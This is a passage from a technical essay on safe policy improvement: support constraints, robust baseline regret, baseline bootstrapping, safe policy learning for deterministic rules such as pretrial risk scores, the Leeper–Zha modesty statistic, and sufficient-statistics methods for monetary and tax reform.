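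How much SCORE could improve a policy depended on the demonstrations used to train it. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies to pick up a cube, one with extra examples of perfect grasps and the other with extra examples of dropping the cube and trying again. The base policies did equally well, but SCORE reached 40% success with the first and 100% with the second. SCORE could also adapt a policy for grasping bottles to carrots, because that policy sometimes pinched the neck of a bottle. It could not produce pinching in a policy for grasping cups, which had never pinched.

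### How much support a public rule has

Yu and colleagues prove that their approach finds the best policy within the support. The proof assumes that a workable policy stays workable if you change how often it takes each of its actions. It also assumes that the simulator ranks workable policies in the order of their real performance. The second assumption is plausible when success means lifting a cube. It is false in the tax office, because the simulator ranks freezing above telephoning. Freezing is within the support, so a support constraint would let the office freeze every account.

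For a deterministic law, the constraint has the opposite problem. If everyone in a bracket pays 30%, the support contains only that rate, so the constraint permits only the existing law. Other methods based on probabilities can't improve on the law either, because a quantilizer has only one action to choose from, and every recorded success and failure involves the same rate. Smoothing the law doesn't solve this, because a normal distribution around 30% gives every rate some probability. The constraint would then permit a rate of 95% without any evidence about its effects.

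Measuring closeness by outcomes partly solves this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their theorem holds for situations alone if the reward doesn't depend directly on the action. Tax rates of 30% and 31% have no overlap as actions but may lead to almost the same distribution of incomes. If the logarithm of income is normally distributed and a reform shifts it by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chi-squared divergence is only 0.01, compared with 1.7 for a shift of a whole standard deviation. This works only if the description of a situation includes everything that matters for welfare, such as take-home pay. The size of the shift is also a forecast by the simulator, so the dynamics problem still applies.

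Real support has to come from actual variation, such as different rates in different regions or in earlier years. Suppose 5% of a country's people live in a region with a 40% rate, and the government considers that rate for everyone. A support constraint allows this without penalty. A cap on the probability ratio would have to be at least 20 to allow it, so the unmodelled harm could be up to 20 times its present average. The chi-squared divergence is 19, so with a correlation of 0.8, the simulated gain would have to exceed 2.6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

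Regional variation is also weaker evidence than a robot's demonstrations. A region may have chosen its rate because of local conditions, and its residents may respond differently if they can no longer avoid the rate by moving to a neighboring region. Rates from decades ago applied to a different economy. Most combinations of past rates are also untested. If each of seven brackets has had three different rates, there are 2,187 possible schedules, and people have lived under only a handful of them.

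Failed reforms may be as useful here as the dropped cubes were for the robot. A tax that a region introduced and then repealed widens the support, and its results help test the assumption about ranking. An analyst can hide the outcomes of several regional rules, have the simulator predict them, and check whether it ranks the rules correctly. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use it to choose freely among them.

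## Changing only what can be shown to be no worse than the status quo

Safe policy improvement limits changes according to the evidence for them. The analyst must show that a new policy does no worse than the old one, usually with a stated probability. The policy can therefore change a lot, but only where there is good data to support the change. A fixed limit on distance would treat tax rates of 40% and 25% alike if they were equally far from the current rate, even if the government knew from a region's experience what a 40% rate does and knew nothing about a 25% rate.

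Let $\Xi$ be the set of all models consistent with the data, and $V_M(\pi)$ the value of a policy in model $M$. The robust criterion is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\Xi}\ \big[V_M(\pi)-V_M(\pi_0)\big]$$

For each candidate policy, the analyst finds the model in $\Xi$ in which it gains least over the status quo, then picks the candidate for which this worst gain is largest. If the status quo is itself a candidate, the winner's worst gain can't be negative, because the status quo gains exactly zero over itself in every model. The chosen policy is then at least as good as the status quo, provided the true model is in $\Xi$. If every alternative does worse than the status quo in at least one model, the analyst keeps the status quo. A ministry that considers only flat taxes doesn't have this fallback if the present tax is graduated.

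### Comparing both rules in the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, worked out this criterion for decisions over many periods. They start from a simulator and an error function $e(x,a)$. For each situation and action, this function limits how far the simulator's probabilities for the next situation can be from the real ones, adding up the absolute differences. If the simulator's probabilities are frequencies in past records, the function can be

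$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\log\frac{|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of records of that action in that situation. All the limits then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten situations, five actions and $\delta$ at 0.05, the limit is 0.17 for 1,000 records and 0.53 for 100. With six or fewer it exceeds 2, the largest difference possible, so the records rule out nothing.

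An older test accepts a new policy only if its worst possible value is at least as high as the best possible value of the status quo. This is much more conservative than comparing the two policies in the same model. Suppose a better way of paying a benefit raises welfare by 1, while next year's economy will either add 10 or subtract 10 under both rules. The older test rejects the reform because the new rule could end at −9 and the old one at +10. It would even reject the status quo compared with itself, because −10 is below +10. Yet the reform is better by 1 in either model (11 against 10, or −9 against −10). Petrik and colleagues use these numbers in an example where the older test rejects even the best policy.

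Much of the uncertainty in an economic forecast is shared in this way, since growth and interest rates affect the outcome under almost any tax law. Uncertainty about how people will respond to the new law affects only the outcome under that law, so the criterion does not reduce its effect on the comparison.

The best policy under the criterion may have to be random. Suppose one reform gains 1 if model A is true and nothing if model B is true, and another does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain, but applying each in half of all cases guarantees a gain of one half. Petrik and colleagues prove that a planner restricted to deterministic policies can lose the entire guaranteed gain. A government could get the same protection by running two reforms side by side, but it would treat similar people differently.

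Comparing both policies in one model also makes the problem hard to solve. In ordinary robust optimization, an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities one situation at a time, working backwards. Here the adversary must choose one set of probabilities that hurts the new policy and helps the old one, and the two policies may reach a given situation at different rates, so the adversary can't treat each situation separately. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

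Their practical algorithm assumes that the simulator makes no error about the existing policy's own actions. The status quo then has the same value in every model, and an efficient method can solve the remaining problem. The assumption is plausible when the records come from a fixed rule applied many times. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the assumption removes all caution when the existing policy gives every action some probability, because the algorithm then treats the simulator as exact everywhere.

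The method works much better when its users know which parts of a simulator to trust. In one of Petrik and colleagues' tests, a planner buys and sells electricity with a battery. Battery physics is well understood, so only the movement between ten price levels is uncertain, rather than the outcomes of 1,000 combinations of situation and action. The practical algorithm did best for most sample sizes, though the averages cover only five runs. Similarly, a tax simulator can calculate what each person owes with certainty, but taxpayers' behavior is uncertain.

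### Copying the old rule where records are few

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard computation with a simple rule called baseline bootstrapping. They count how often each action appears in the records for each situation. Where the count is below a threshold $n$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The optimizer may distribute the remaining probability freely among the other actions, using a model fitted to the records.

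This can work well for the tax office of the earlier sections, whose simulator was badly wrong only about freezing accounts. Ten thousand of its records would contain about 8,999 reminders, 1,000 calls and one freeze. With a threshold of 100, the office must keep freezing 0.01% of accounts but may replace every reminder with a call, which raises the true value from 0.099 to 0.999. The rule allows the good change and blocks the bad one because it depends on the evidence for each action, not on the size of the change.

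The count protects only against errors from having few records. If the office had frozen 2% of accounts, it would have 200 records, enough to pass the threshold. These would reveal the harm only if they included the businesses that failed afterwards, and collecting more records of the wrong outcome would make the office more confident but no safer.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

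$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat V(\pi_0)\big]$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, and the bracket is the gain that the fitted model predicts. For ten situations, five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold must be about 4.7 million records for each action in each situation to reduce the first term to a tenth of $V_{\max}$. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee, so the support for those settings comes from the experimental results.

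The case for bootstrapping is fairly strong in small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting and measured both the average performance of the resulting policies and that of the worst 1%. In a five-by-five grid where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6, ordinary learning improved the average but often produced terrible policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because it favored actions that appeared only once or twice in the records and had turned out well by luck. Bootstrapping almost always avoided this. A standard robust method did worse than ordinary learning because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

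The value of copying the baseline depends on how good it is. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and had the best average performance, while bootstrapping was too cautious on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only the bootstrapping methods were close to safe in the worst runs. A variant that can lower the probability of a rarely observed action, but never raise it, usually did even better, although it has no proof of safety.

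A hard threshold treats an action with 99 records the same as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit on total change in each situation, and changes to poorly documented actions count more toward that limit. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, a limit that allows the tax office to switch 24 cases from reminders to calls would allow it to switch only one from a reminder to a freeze. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) keeps the threshold but needs less data because it uses known relations between the model's parameters.

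These methods learn once from a fixed set of records, whereas *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that keeps trying new policies in the real environment. It may try one only if a pessimistic estimate of its total reward so far, including the new trial, is at least a share $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned. Otherwise it runs the baseline. Because the condition applies to the running total, it can permit a large loss in a single period. With $\alpha$ at 5%, for example, 19 years under the baseline would permit a twentieth year with no welfare at all.

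### When no case received the other decision

Bootstrapping, like a support constraint, can't change a deterministic law. If the law denies a benefit to everyone above an income limit, the data contain no one above the limit who received it, which statisticians call a lack of overlap. Standard methods for learning policies from data need every person to have had some chance of each decision, because they divide by that chance.

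In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) designed a method for deterministic rules. Where a candidate rule agrees with the existing one, they use the recorded outcomes. Where it differs, they use the worst outcome their assumptions allow. They then choose the candidate with the highest total. If they assume only that outcomes lie between zero and one, the worst outcome is zero, and a change can pass only if the existing decision's drawbacks outweigh the greatest benefit it could bring. Any other change needs an assumption that links the people who received a decision to those who did not.

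In their one-variable example, each person has a whole-number score, and the existing rule treats everyone with a score of 10 or more. Treatment is free and raises everyone's odds of success by 16%, which increases the probability of success by at most 3.7 percentage points. The best rule would treat everyone and raise welfare by 4.2%. The analyst doesn't know this, because nobody with a score below 10 has ever received treatment.

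The linking assumption is that the success rate of treated people changes by at most 0.91 percentage points from one score to the next. If $m_{10}$ is the recorded success rate of treated people with a score of 10, the success rate of treated people with a lower score $j$ must be at least

$$L_j=m_{10}-0.0091\,(10-j)$$

The safe rule treats people with score $j$ if $L_j$ is above their success rate without treatment. At a score of 9, this floor is 0.9 points below $m_{10}$. At a score of 4, it is 5.5 points below $m_{10}$ but still above the untreated success rate, while at a score of 3 it no longer is. The safe rule therefore lowers the cutoff from 10 to 4 and raises welfare by 2.5%, about 60% of the possible gain. People with scores from 0 to 3 would also benefit from treatment, but the safe rule misses this gain because it treats people only when the floor guarantees a benefit.

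Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the loss from this caution can't exceed a measure of the uncertainty that remains under the assumptions. Stronger assumptions reduce the loss but are more likely to be false. The example uses the true limit on how fast success rates change, which a real analyst would have to guess.

The existing rule also determines which changes in treatment the analyst can justify. Suppose a program treats only people with two risk factors. Untreated people succeed 50% of the time with neither factor, 60% with one of them and 65% with the other. If the effects add up, people with both would succeed 75% of the time without treatment. If they succeed only 70% of the time with treatment, the safe rule stops treating them. But it can't extend treatment to anyone else, because the treated group is too narrow to show how well treatment would work for them.

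### Pre-trial risk scores in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide on what terms to release people awaiting trial. The assessment uses nine risk factors, and age is the only demographic one. Fixed public formulas turn these factors into a score for the risk of missing court, a score for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed table then turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or cash bail.

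The data come from a field experiment with 1,891 first arrests heard by one judge, who saw the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases. The assessment itself was not random, so two people with the same risk factors always had the same scores. The experiment can therefore show the effect of giving the judge the existing assessment, but it provides no direct evidence about the effect of changing the flag or the recommendation. It still helps because the researchers need assumptions only about how the *effect* of the assessment varies between people, which are usually milder than assumptions about how crime rates vary.

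An arrestee gets the violence flag with four or more points, which are based on current and past offenses, pending charges and youth. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a better cutoff at an 80% confidence level. The result depended on how bad a new violent crime is compared with a flag, whose harms include a higher chance of jail before trial. If the crime is at least as bad as a flag but less than 11 times as bad, the safe rule raises the cutoff to six points, which removes 95% of the flags. If the crime is at least 11 times as bad, the safe rule keeps the existing cutoff, because one additional violent crime for every 11 flags removed would be enough to cancel the benefit, and the data can't rule this out.

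So whether the flag should change depends on how bad one thinks a violent crime is compared with a flag, as well as on the evidence. Someone who thinks the crime is 20 times as bad should keep the cutoff, and someone who thinks it is five times as bad should raise it. The safe rule never flags more people, whichever ratio is used, because the estimated effects of flagging jump so much between five and six points that the method treats almost any effect as possible for people with few points.

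The researchers also let the points for each risk factor vary while keeping the cutoff at four. Again, the safe rule only removed flags, and it returned to the existing points once a violent crime was weighted at least five times as heavily as a flag. When they weighed violent crime against the judge's use of cash bail instead of against the flag, they found no safe improvement at any positive confidence level. Showing the judge the assessment had little effect on the judge or the defendants, and the remaining uncertainty was larger than any likely gain.

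The overall recommendation stayed the same for similar reasons. The existing table recommends cash bail if either score is five or six, so nobody with such a score ever had a recommendation for a signature bond. The data could therefore support only changes towards more cash bail, among people with middling scores. But only three people with a new-crime score of three, and two with a missed-court score of two, had a recommendation for cash bail. If the researchers ignored sampling error, the table became harsher as the cost of violent crime rose. With any allowance for sampling error, the table stayed the same, except in the extreme case where a violent crime costs no more than recommending cash bail. The rule then recommended a signature bond for almost everyone, which Ben-Michael and colleagues attribute to a loose bound in their method.

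### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside the assumed class of models. In Dane County, the researchers limited how fast effects can change to three times the largest jump they had estimated between neighboring scores. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and their main result was not very sensitive to it, but a sharper jump among people who never received the other decision would not show up in the data. An 80% confidence level also leaves a one-in-five chance that the estimated range misses the truth. Even when the range contains the truth, the theorem for finite samples allows a further loss for sampling error. With 1,891 cases and a 5% chance that the loss exceeds this allowance, one part of the allowance alone is 56% of the largest utility in the problem.

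Another assumption is that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to avoid effects of one case on another. The assumption is much less plausible for taxes and benefits. A training program offered to one unemployed person in a hundred may help the trainees partly by letting them take jobs that others would have had. Offering it to everyone would then achieve less than the trial suggests. A change in income tax can also alter wages for people whose own tax stays the same.

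The guarantee covers average welfare. A reform that gives 100 euros to each of nine million people and takes 500 euros from each of one million would pass because it raises the average by 40 euros. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest also requiring safety for each subgroup, but warn that this may reduce the possible overall improvement.

### Several goals, groups and individuals

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, extend the guarantee to several outcomes. The analyst chooses a goal to maximize and guardrail outcomes, each with a maximum percentage decline from the baseline. A labor ministry might maximize employment while allowing no fall in poor families' incomes and at most a 1% fall in revenue. The chosen policy respects all the guardrails at once with a stated probability.

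A policy chosen from many candidates tends to look better in the data than it is. This is the same effect as simulator exploitation, except that it comes from chance rather than modeling errors. Analysts often guard against it by choosing a policy with half of the data and testing it with the other half, but this weakens both steps. Cho and colleagues instead use all the data for both, adding noise to the selection so that no single record has much influence on which policies they test. On data about text messages from a technology company, their method found policies that passed the test up to four times as often as other approaches did. The method needs every person in the data to have had some chance of each treatment, so it works for a pilot but not for a deterministic law.

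*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learned rule leave some cases undecided and uses the baseline for those cases. The combined rule must pass a test on separate data before it replaces the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, this procedure chose a rule worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the logic of the robust criterion to groups. It chooses the prediction rule whose smallest relative improvement over the baseline, across all groups, is largest. Since the baseline improves on itself by zero for every group, the chosen rule can't predict worse than the baseline for any of them. Minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from what would be best for a group, has no such guarantee and can harm a group that has little to gain. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*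 (2023) limits the estimated risk of harming chosen subgroups. It also works without overlap, but then relies on prior assumptions about how smoothly effects vary.

Protecting individuals is harder still. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, point out that a treatment can help 60% of a group, harm the other 40% by the same amount and still raise the average outcome. They limit the harm rate, the probability that a person receives the treatment and does worse than under the status quo. A 5% limit still allows a program covering a million people to harm up to 50,000 of them on average.

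Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. Suppose half of a group would find work without training and 60% would with it. Training might harm nobody, or 40% of the group might find work only without it and 50% only with it. A trial would give the same results in both cases. Jin and Egami therefore set an upper limit on the harm. A person is harmed only if they would fail with the treatment and succeed without it, so they count either treated failures or untreated successes as possible harms, whichever gives the tighter limit. They offer treatment only to people for whom the evidence against harm is strong enough. In a randomized experiment, their guarantee holds without a model of the outcomes.

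Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalize the harm rate in decisions over several periods. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is the worse choice for the patient 50% of the time. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers this harm rate to 25%.

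Their estimate depends on an assumed correlation between a person's outcomes under the two treatments, which cannot be estimated from any data. If a treatment raises a normally distributed outcome by half a standard deviation on average, it harms 36% of people when the correlation is zero and 13% when it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

A low limit on individual harm suits programs, such as training, that a government can offer to some people and not others. It would rule out most tax reforms. If a reform raises as much revenue as the old law and lowers some people's taxes, other people have to pay more, and their loss is certain even without a model of behavior.

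## When a reform is small enough for people to keep behaving as before

A forecasting model fitted under one policy stays accurate as long as people keep behaving as they did under that policy. According to the Lucas critique, a change of policy can alter that behavior, but the critique doesn't specify how large the change must be. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) proposed a test for monetary policy. The test is the closest thing in economics to a trust region, because it identifies a range of policies within which a model fitted under the old policy should still forecast well.

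### Inferring the rule from what the authorities do

In Leeper and Zha's model, a central bank sets the growth of the money supply under one of two regimes. Money grows by about 3% a year under one and 13% under the other. The bank switches between them at random, staying in the low-growth regime for 30 years on average and the high-growth regime for 10. Within a regime, each month's growth depends on the previous month's growth and a random surprise. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each.

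A forecaster who advises the bank has only a linear model, which is right as long as everyone keeps believing in the low-growth regime. The forecaster represents a proposed policy as a series of surprises within that regime, and the model predicts their direct effect. But the surprises may also lead people to suspect that the regime has changed, so that they expect different policy in future and set different prices now. The model leaves out this second effect, which Leeper and Zha call the expectations-formation effect.

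The forecaster can still check whether the direct effect is unusually large. The modesty statistic divides it by its normal standard deviation:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}C_s\,e_{K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}C_s^2}}$$

Here $e_t$ is the surprise in period $t$, in units of its usual standard deviation, $C_s$ is the effect of a one-unit surprise after $s$ periods, and $K$ is the forecast horizon. A policy is modest if $|Z|$ is well below 2. Under the old regime, $|Z|$ would exceed 2 only about 5% of the time, so people who see such a value have reason to doubt that the regime is still the same.

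Suppose a country's tax rate usually differs from what people expected by about one percentage point. A rate one point higher than expected lowers taxable income by 1% in the same year, and the effect halves every year after that. Over four years, ordinary surprises give taxable income a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+0.25^2+0.125^2}=1.15\%$. If the rate is 1.25 points higher than expected every year, taxable income in the fourth year is 2.34% lower, and $Z$ is 2.03 in size, just past the warning level. If the rate is five points higher than expected in the first year and as expected after that, taxable income in the fourth year is only 0.63% lower, and $Z$ is 0.54 in size. The result depends on the horizon, because the five-point surprise gives a $Z$ of 5 in size at the end of the first year.

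### Why a small lasting change can do more harm to a forecast

Beliefs respond to persistence in a similar way. Suppose monthly surprises average zero under the old regime and one standard deviation under the other. A surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation is 1.18 times as likely under the other regime. One such month is weak evidence, but 24 of them together favor the other regime by about 55 to one, enough to outweigh 98% confidence in the old one.

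A very large surprise changes people's beliefs immediately, but only briefly. In one of Leeper and Zha's simulations, four months of eight-standard-deviation surprises made people almost certain that the regime had changed, but they returned to their old belief when the surprises stopped. The table shows the effects on prices and output after four years, all measured in standard deviations of the normal direct effect. The first two columns of figures are therefore the modesty statistic.

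| Surprises | Other regime | Direct, prices | Direct, output | Beliefs, prices | Beliefs, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | very different | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
| 8 for 4 months | very different | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 for 48 months | very different | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 for 48 months | very different, but lasts a year | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
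| 2/3 for 48 months | similar | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 8 for 4 months | similar | 5.55 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The first two rows have the same total surprise. In the first, the change in beliefs cancels the whole gain in output, so a forecaster using the linear model would have wrongly predicted a boom. In the second, beliefs have almost no effect after four years.

The statistic also gives false alarms. For the last two rows, Leeper and Zha fitted the regimes to US data, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year. The sustained surprises raised prices by 19% and output by 4%, but people kept believing in the old regime, and the linear forecast was nearly right. Leeper and Zha therefore call a high value a necessary but not sufficient condition for the Lucas critique to matter.

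Even "necessary" holds only if people start with a firm belief in the old regime. If they already half expect a new one, a policy with a small direct effect may change their beliefs a lot, and the statistic can fail to reflect this. A government that has just won an election on a promise of tax reform should not rely on the statistic.

These results count against limiting the size of each step without limiting the number of steps. If simulated welfare keeps rising in one direction, the planner takes the full step every time, which is the pattern most likely to change people's beliefs. When the effects of a surprise don't fade, a constant surprise of size $e$ gives $Z=e\sqrt{K}$. A surprise of half a standard deviation, which no reasonable limit on single steps would catch, reaches the warning level after 16 periods. A limit on total distance from the status quo stops the rate from moving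 further, but a rate that stays slightly above what people expected is also a persistent surprise. The limit would have to account for both the size of a departure and how long it lasts.

Unlike monetary policy, tax rates are written in law, so people don't have to infer the current rate. They do have to guess whether it will last and whether more increases will follow. Someone deciding whether to train for a new career or move abroad cares more about this than about next year's tax bill. A simulator whose workers adapt only to the current tax schedule leaves out these guesses.

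### Which Federal Reserve policies were modest

To apply the test, Leeper and Zha fitted a linear model to monthly US data from 1959 to 1998. The model's six variables are output, consumer prices, unemployment, the money supply, commodity prices and the federal funds rate (the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers).

In September 1990 the funds rate was 8.20%. Keeping it there for four years would have been far from modest, even though it sounds like the most cautious policy possible. $Z$ was −7.1 for output, −4.5 for prices and 6.7 for unemployment. The Federal Reserve normally changes the rate as the economy changes, so holding it constant would have required larger and larger departures from its usual behavior, averaging more than two standard deviations in the fourth year.

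The status quo policy that serves as the anchor is the rule the authorities follow in responding to events, and today's policy setting is only the result of applying that rule today. For example, a government that normally raises its tax brackets with inflation departs from the status quo if it freezes them.

The choices the Federal Reserve actually debated were modest. In October 1990 its policy committee disagreed about whether to ease. The cuts that followed, which took the rate to 6.91% by January, had a $Z$ below 0.2 for all three outcomes. A tighter alternative, with the rate at 8.95%, had a $Z$ of at most 1.5, even though its first surprise was 2.3 standard deviations. Choosing the tighter policy over the cuts still raised the forecast probability of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. The increase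 of one percentage point in early 1994 was also modest.

It is unclear how well the warning level of 2 works in practice. Leeper and Zha found that the economy's responses to monetary policy were stable over the whole period, so either the regime never changed or the regimes were too similar to tell apart. Data like these contain few failed forecasts, so they provide little evidence of where forecasts begin to fail. In the interview *Eric Leeper* (Haltom 2015), Leeper said that economists don't know a lot about how far policymakers can depart from a rule before people's beliefs about it change.

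An optimal policy can easily fall outside the modest range. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for the funds rate over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only data available at the time. To follow the path through surprises alone, the Federal Reserve would have needed much tighter policy than it actually set, with large surprises for several quarters in a row. Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge that this makes it less credible that the public would be surprised every time. They also study a central bank that announces its path in advance, which avoids this problem but requires evidence on how people respond to announcements.

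### The optimal policy perturbation

A policymaker can also look for improvements near the current policy without a full model of the economy. The method in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2023) needs only a forecast of how far each outcome will be from its target under the current policy and an estimate of how a policy surprise changes each outcome. Researchers can obtain that estimate from past surprises.

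Let $Y$ be the list of forecast gaps and $R$ the list of effects of a one-unit surprise, and let the loss be the sum of the squared gaps. The optimal policy perturbation is

$$\delta^*=-(R'R)^{-1}R'Y$$

With a single instrument, $R'Y$ is the sum of each effect times the matching gap, and $R'R$ is the sum of the squared effects. Suppose inflation will be two points above target and unemployment will be on target. A one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation and raises unemployment by half a point each. Then $R'Y=-1$ and $R'R=0.5$, so the rate should rise by two points. Both gaps become one point, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.

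At the best policy, a small surprise in either direction can't reduce the loss, so $R'Y=0$. In a linear model, a deliberate change has the same effect as a surprise of the same size, so a change of $\delta$ moves the gaps from $Y$ to $Y+R\delta$. Setting $R'(Y+R\delta)=0$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the formula.

An earlier version of the article, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2022), explains that a nonzero $R'Y$ means the current policy is not optimal in a wide class of models, including ones in which the policy regime can change. The estimated size of the best adjustment is reliable only in a narrower class that excludes such changes. If a reform might alter people's beliefs about the regime, local evidence can therefore show that the policy can be improved without showing how much to change it.

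The formula also doesn't limit how far the recommended policy can be from the current one. It extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the current policy to the predicted optimum. The optimizer in the straight-line tax model overshot the best rate by extrapolating in the same way.

Barnichon and Mesters found that the best adjustments to the US federal funds rate since 1990 were mostly small, averaging a quarter of a percentage point in either direction. The main exceptions came around the Great Recession. The Federal Reserve should have cut the rate faster in early 2008, given what it knew at the time, and later the rate was about one percentage point too high because it could not go below zero. *Policy evaluation with Sufficient Macro Statistics* (Mesters and Barnichon, 2025) reviews these methods and applies them to the European Central Bank's performance from 1999 to 2023.

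### Uncertain estimates and smaller moves

The estimated effects appear in the denominator of the formula, so underestimating them makes the recommended policy change too large. In the interest-rate example, suppose the researchers estimate effects of 0.1 when the true effects are 0.5. The formula then recommends a rise of ten points instead of two. Inflation ends up three points below its target and unemployment five points above its own, and the loss rises from 4 to 34.

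Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, recommend an older and more cautious formula. For a single instrument and equally weighted targets, it is

$$\delta_C=-\frac{R'Y}{R'R+C}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the squared standard errors of the estimated effects. If each standard error is 0.25, then $C=0.125$. With the mistaken estimates, the cautious formula recommends a rise of 1.4 points, and the loss falls to 2.2. With the correct estimates it recommends 1.6 points, so the insurance costs little.

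The cautious formula is also a form of anchored optimization, because the policy it gives exactly minimizes the estimated loss plus a penalty of $C\delta^2$ for moving away from the status quo. The measured uncertainty of the estimates determines the penalty weight, so the policymaker doesn't have to set it by judgment.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with more than one target, doing nothing is the only rule that minimizes worst-case expected loss, so a policymaker who cares only about the worst case should leave policy unchanged. This is because the instrument may be useless. For example, it may help one target exactly as much as it hurts another, in which case any response to noisy estimates makes the outcome worse on average. With a single instrument, the cautious formula's worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4% higher than the loss from doing nothing, and the formula does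 much better than doing nothing when the instrument works and the estimates are good.

A test of both formulas used US forecasts from 1980 to 2022, with inflation and unemployment over 20 quarters as the targets. The cautious formula moved the interest rate 71% as far as the ordinary one did. In 10,000 simulated histories, it lowered the average loss by about a tenth of the loss from doing nothing. The ordinary formula was always more likely than the cautious one to leave the economy worse off than no change would have, and often twice as likely.

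This protection covers random noise but not systematic error. In the simplest case, with one instrument and one target, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if the estimate may be even slightly biased, doing nothing is once more the only rule with the best worst case. They advise policymakers to prefer estimates with little bias, even if noisier. Estimates from a simulator usually have little noise but may have a large bias. Near the status quo, a noisy estimate from real reforms may therefore be a better guide than a precise one from a simulator.

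### Small tax reforms

Public finance has a longer tradition of reasoning from small changes. In the 1970s, Martin Feldstein and Roger Guesnerie asked which small reforms would improve an existing tax system, instead of what an ideal system would look like. Emmanuel Saez later derived optimal tax rates from the condition that no small reform can raise welfare. Chetty (2008) showed in *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis* that a few measured responses can answer many such questions without a full model, an approach now called "sufficient statistics".

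*Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (Kleven, 2020) gives a general form of the central result, that the effect of a small tax reform on economic efficiency equals the change in revenue caused by changes in behavior. If a small tax rise would bring in 100 million euros with no change in behavior but actually brings in 75 million, the efficiency loss is 25 million.

The result holds because people have already chosen what suits them best. Someone who works an hour less because of a slightly higher tax was nearly indifferent about that hour, so the change in behavior barely affects their own welfare, although the lost tax revenue affects everyone else.

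Whether the reform is worthwhile also depends on who pays. If a euro lost by these taxpayers counts for as much as 60 cents of public money, their loss of 100 million counts as 60 million. The government gains 75 million, so the reform has a net benefit of 15 million.

Predicting the effects of some reforms takes even less evidence. Moore (2022) studies small shifts in the income threshold between two tax brackets. To predict how changes in behavior will affect revenue, an analyst only needs to know what share of taxpayers have incomes right at the threshold. That information is in the tax records from before the reform.

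The general result assumes that only taxes make private benefits differ from social benefits. If high earners gain part of their income at the expense of colleagues, for example, a tax that discourages them does less damage than the revenue lost. Kleven extends the formula to such cases, but the analyst must then estimate these other effects, which may be harder than estimating how people respond to taxes.

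### Why the formulas fail for large reforms

For a single tax rate $\tau$ on goods, and under some simplifying assumptions, the efficiency cost of raising the rate by $\Delta\tau$ is approximately

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\cdot\Delta\tau$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly purchases respond to the price. The formula uses the tax rate and the response from before the reform. Both can change along the way.

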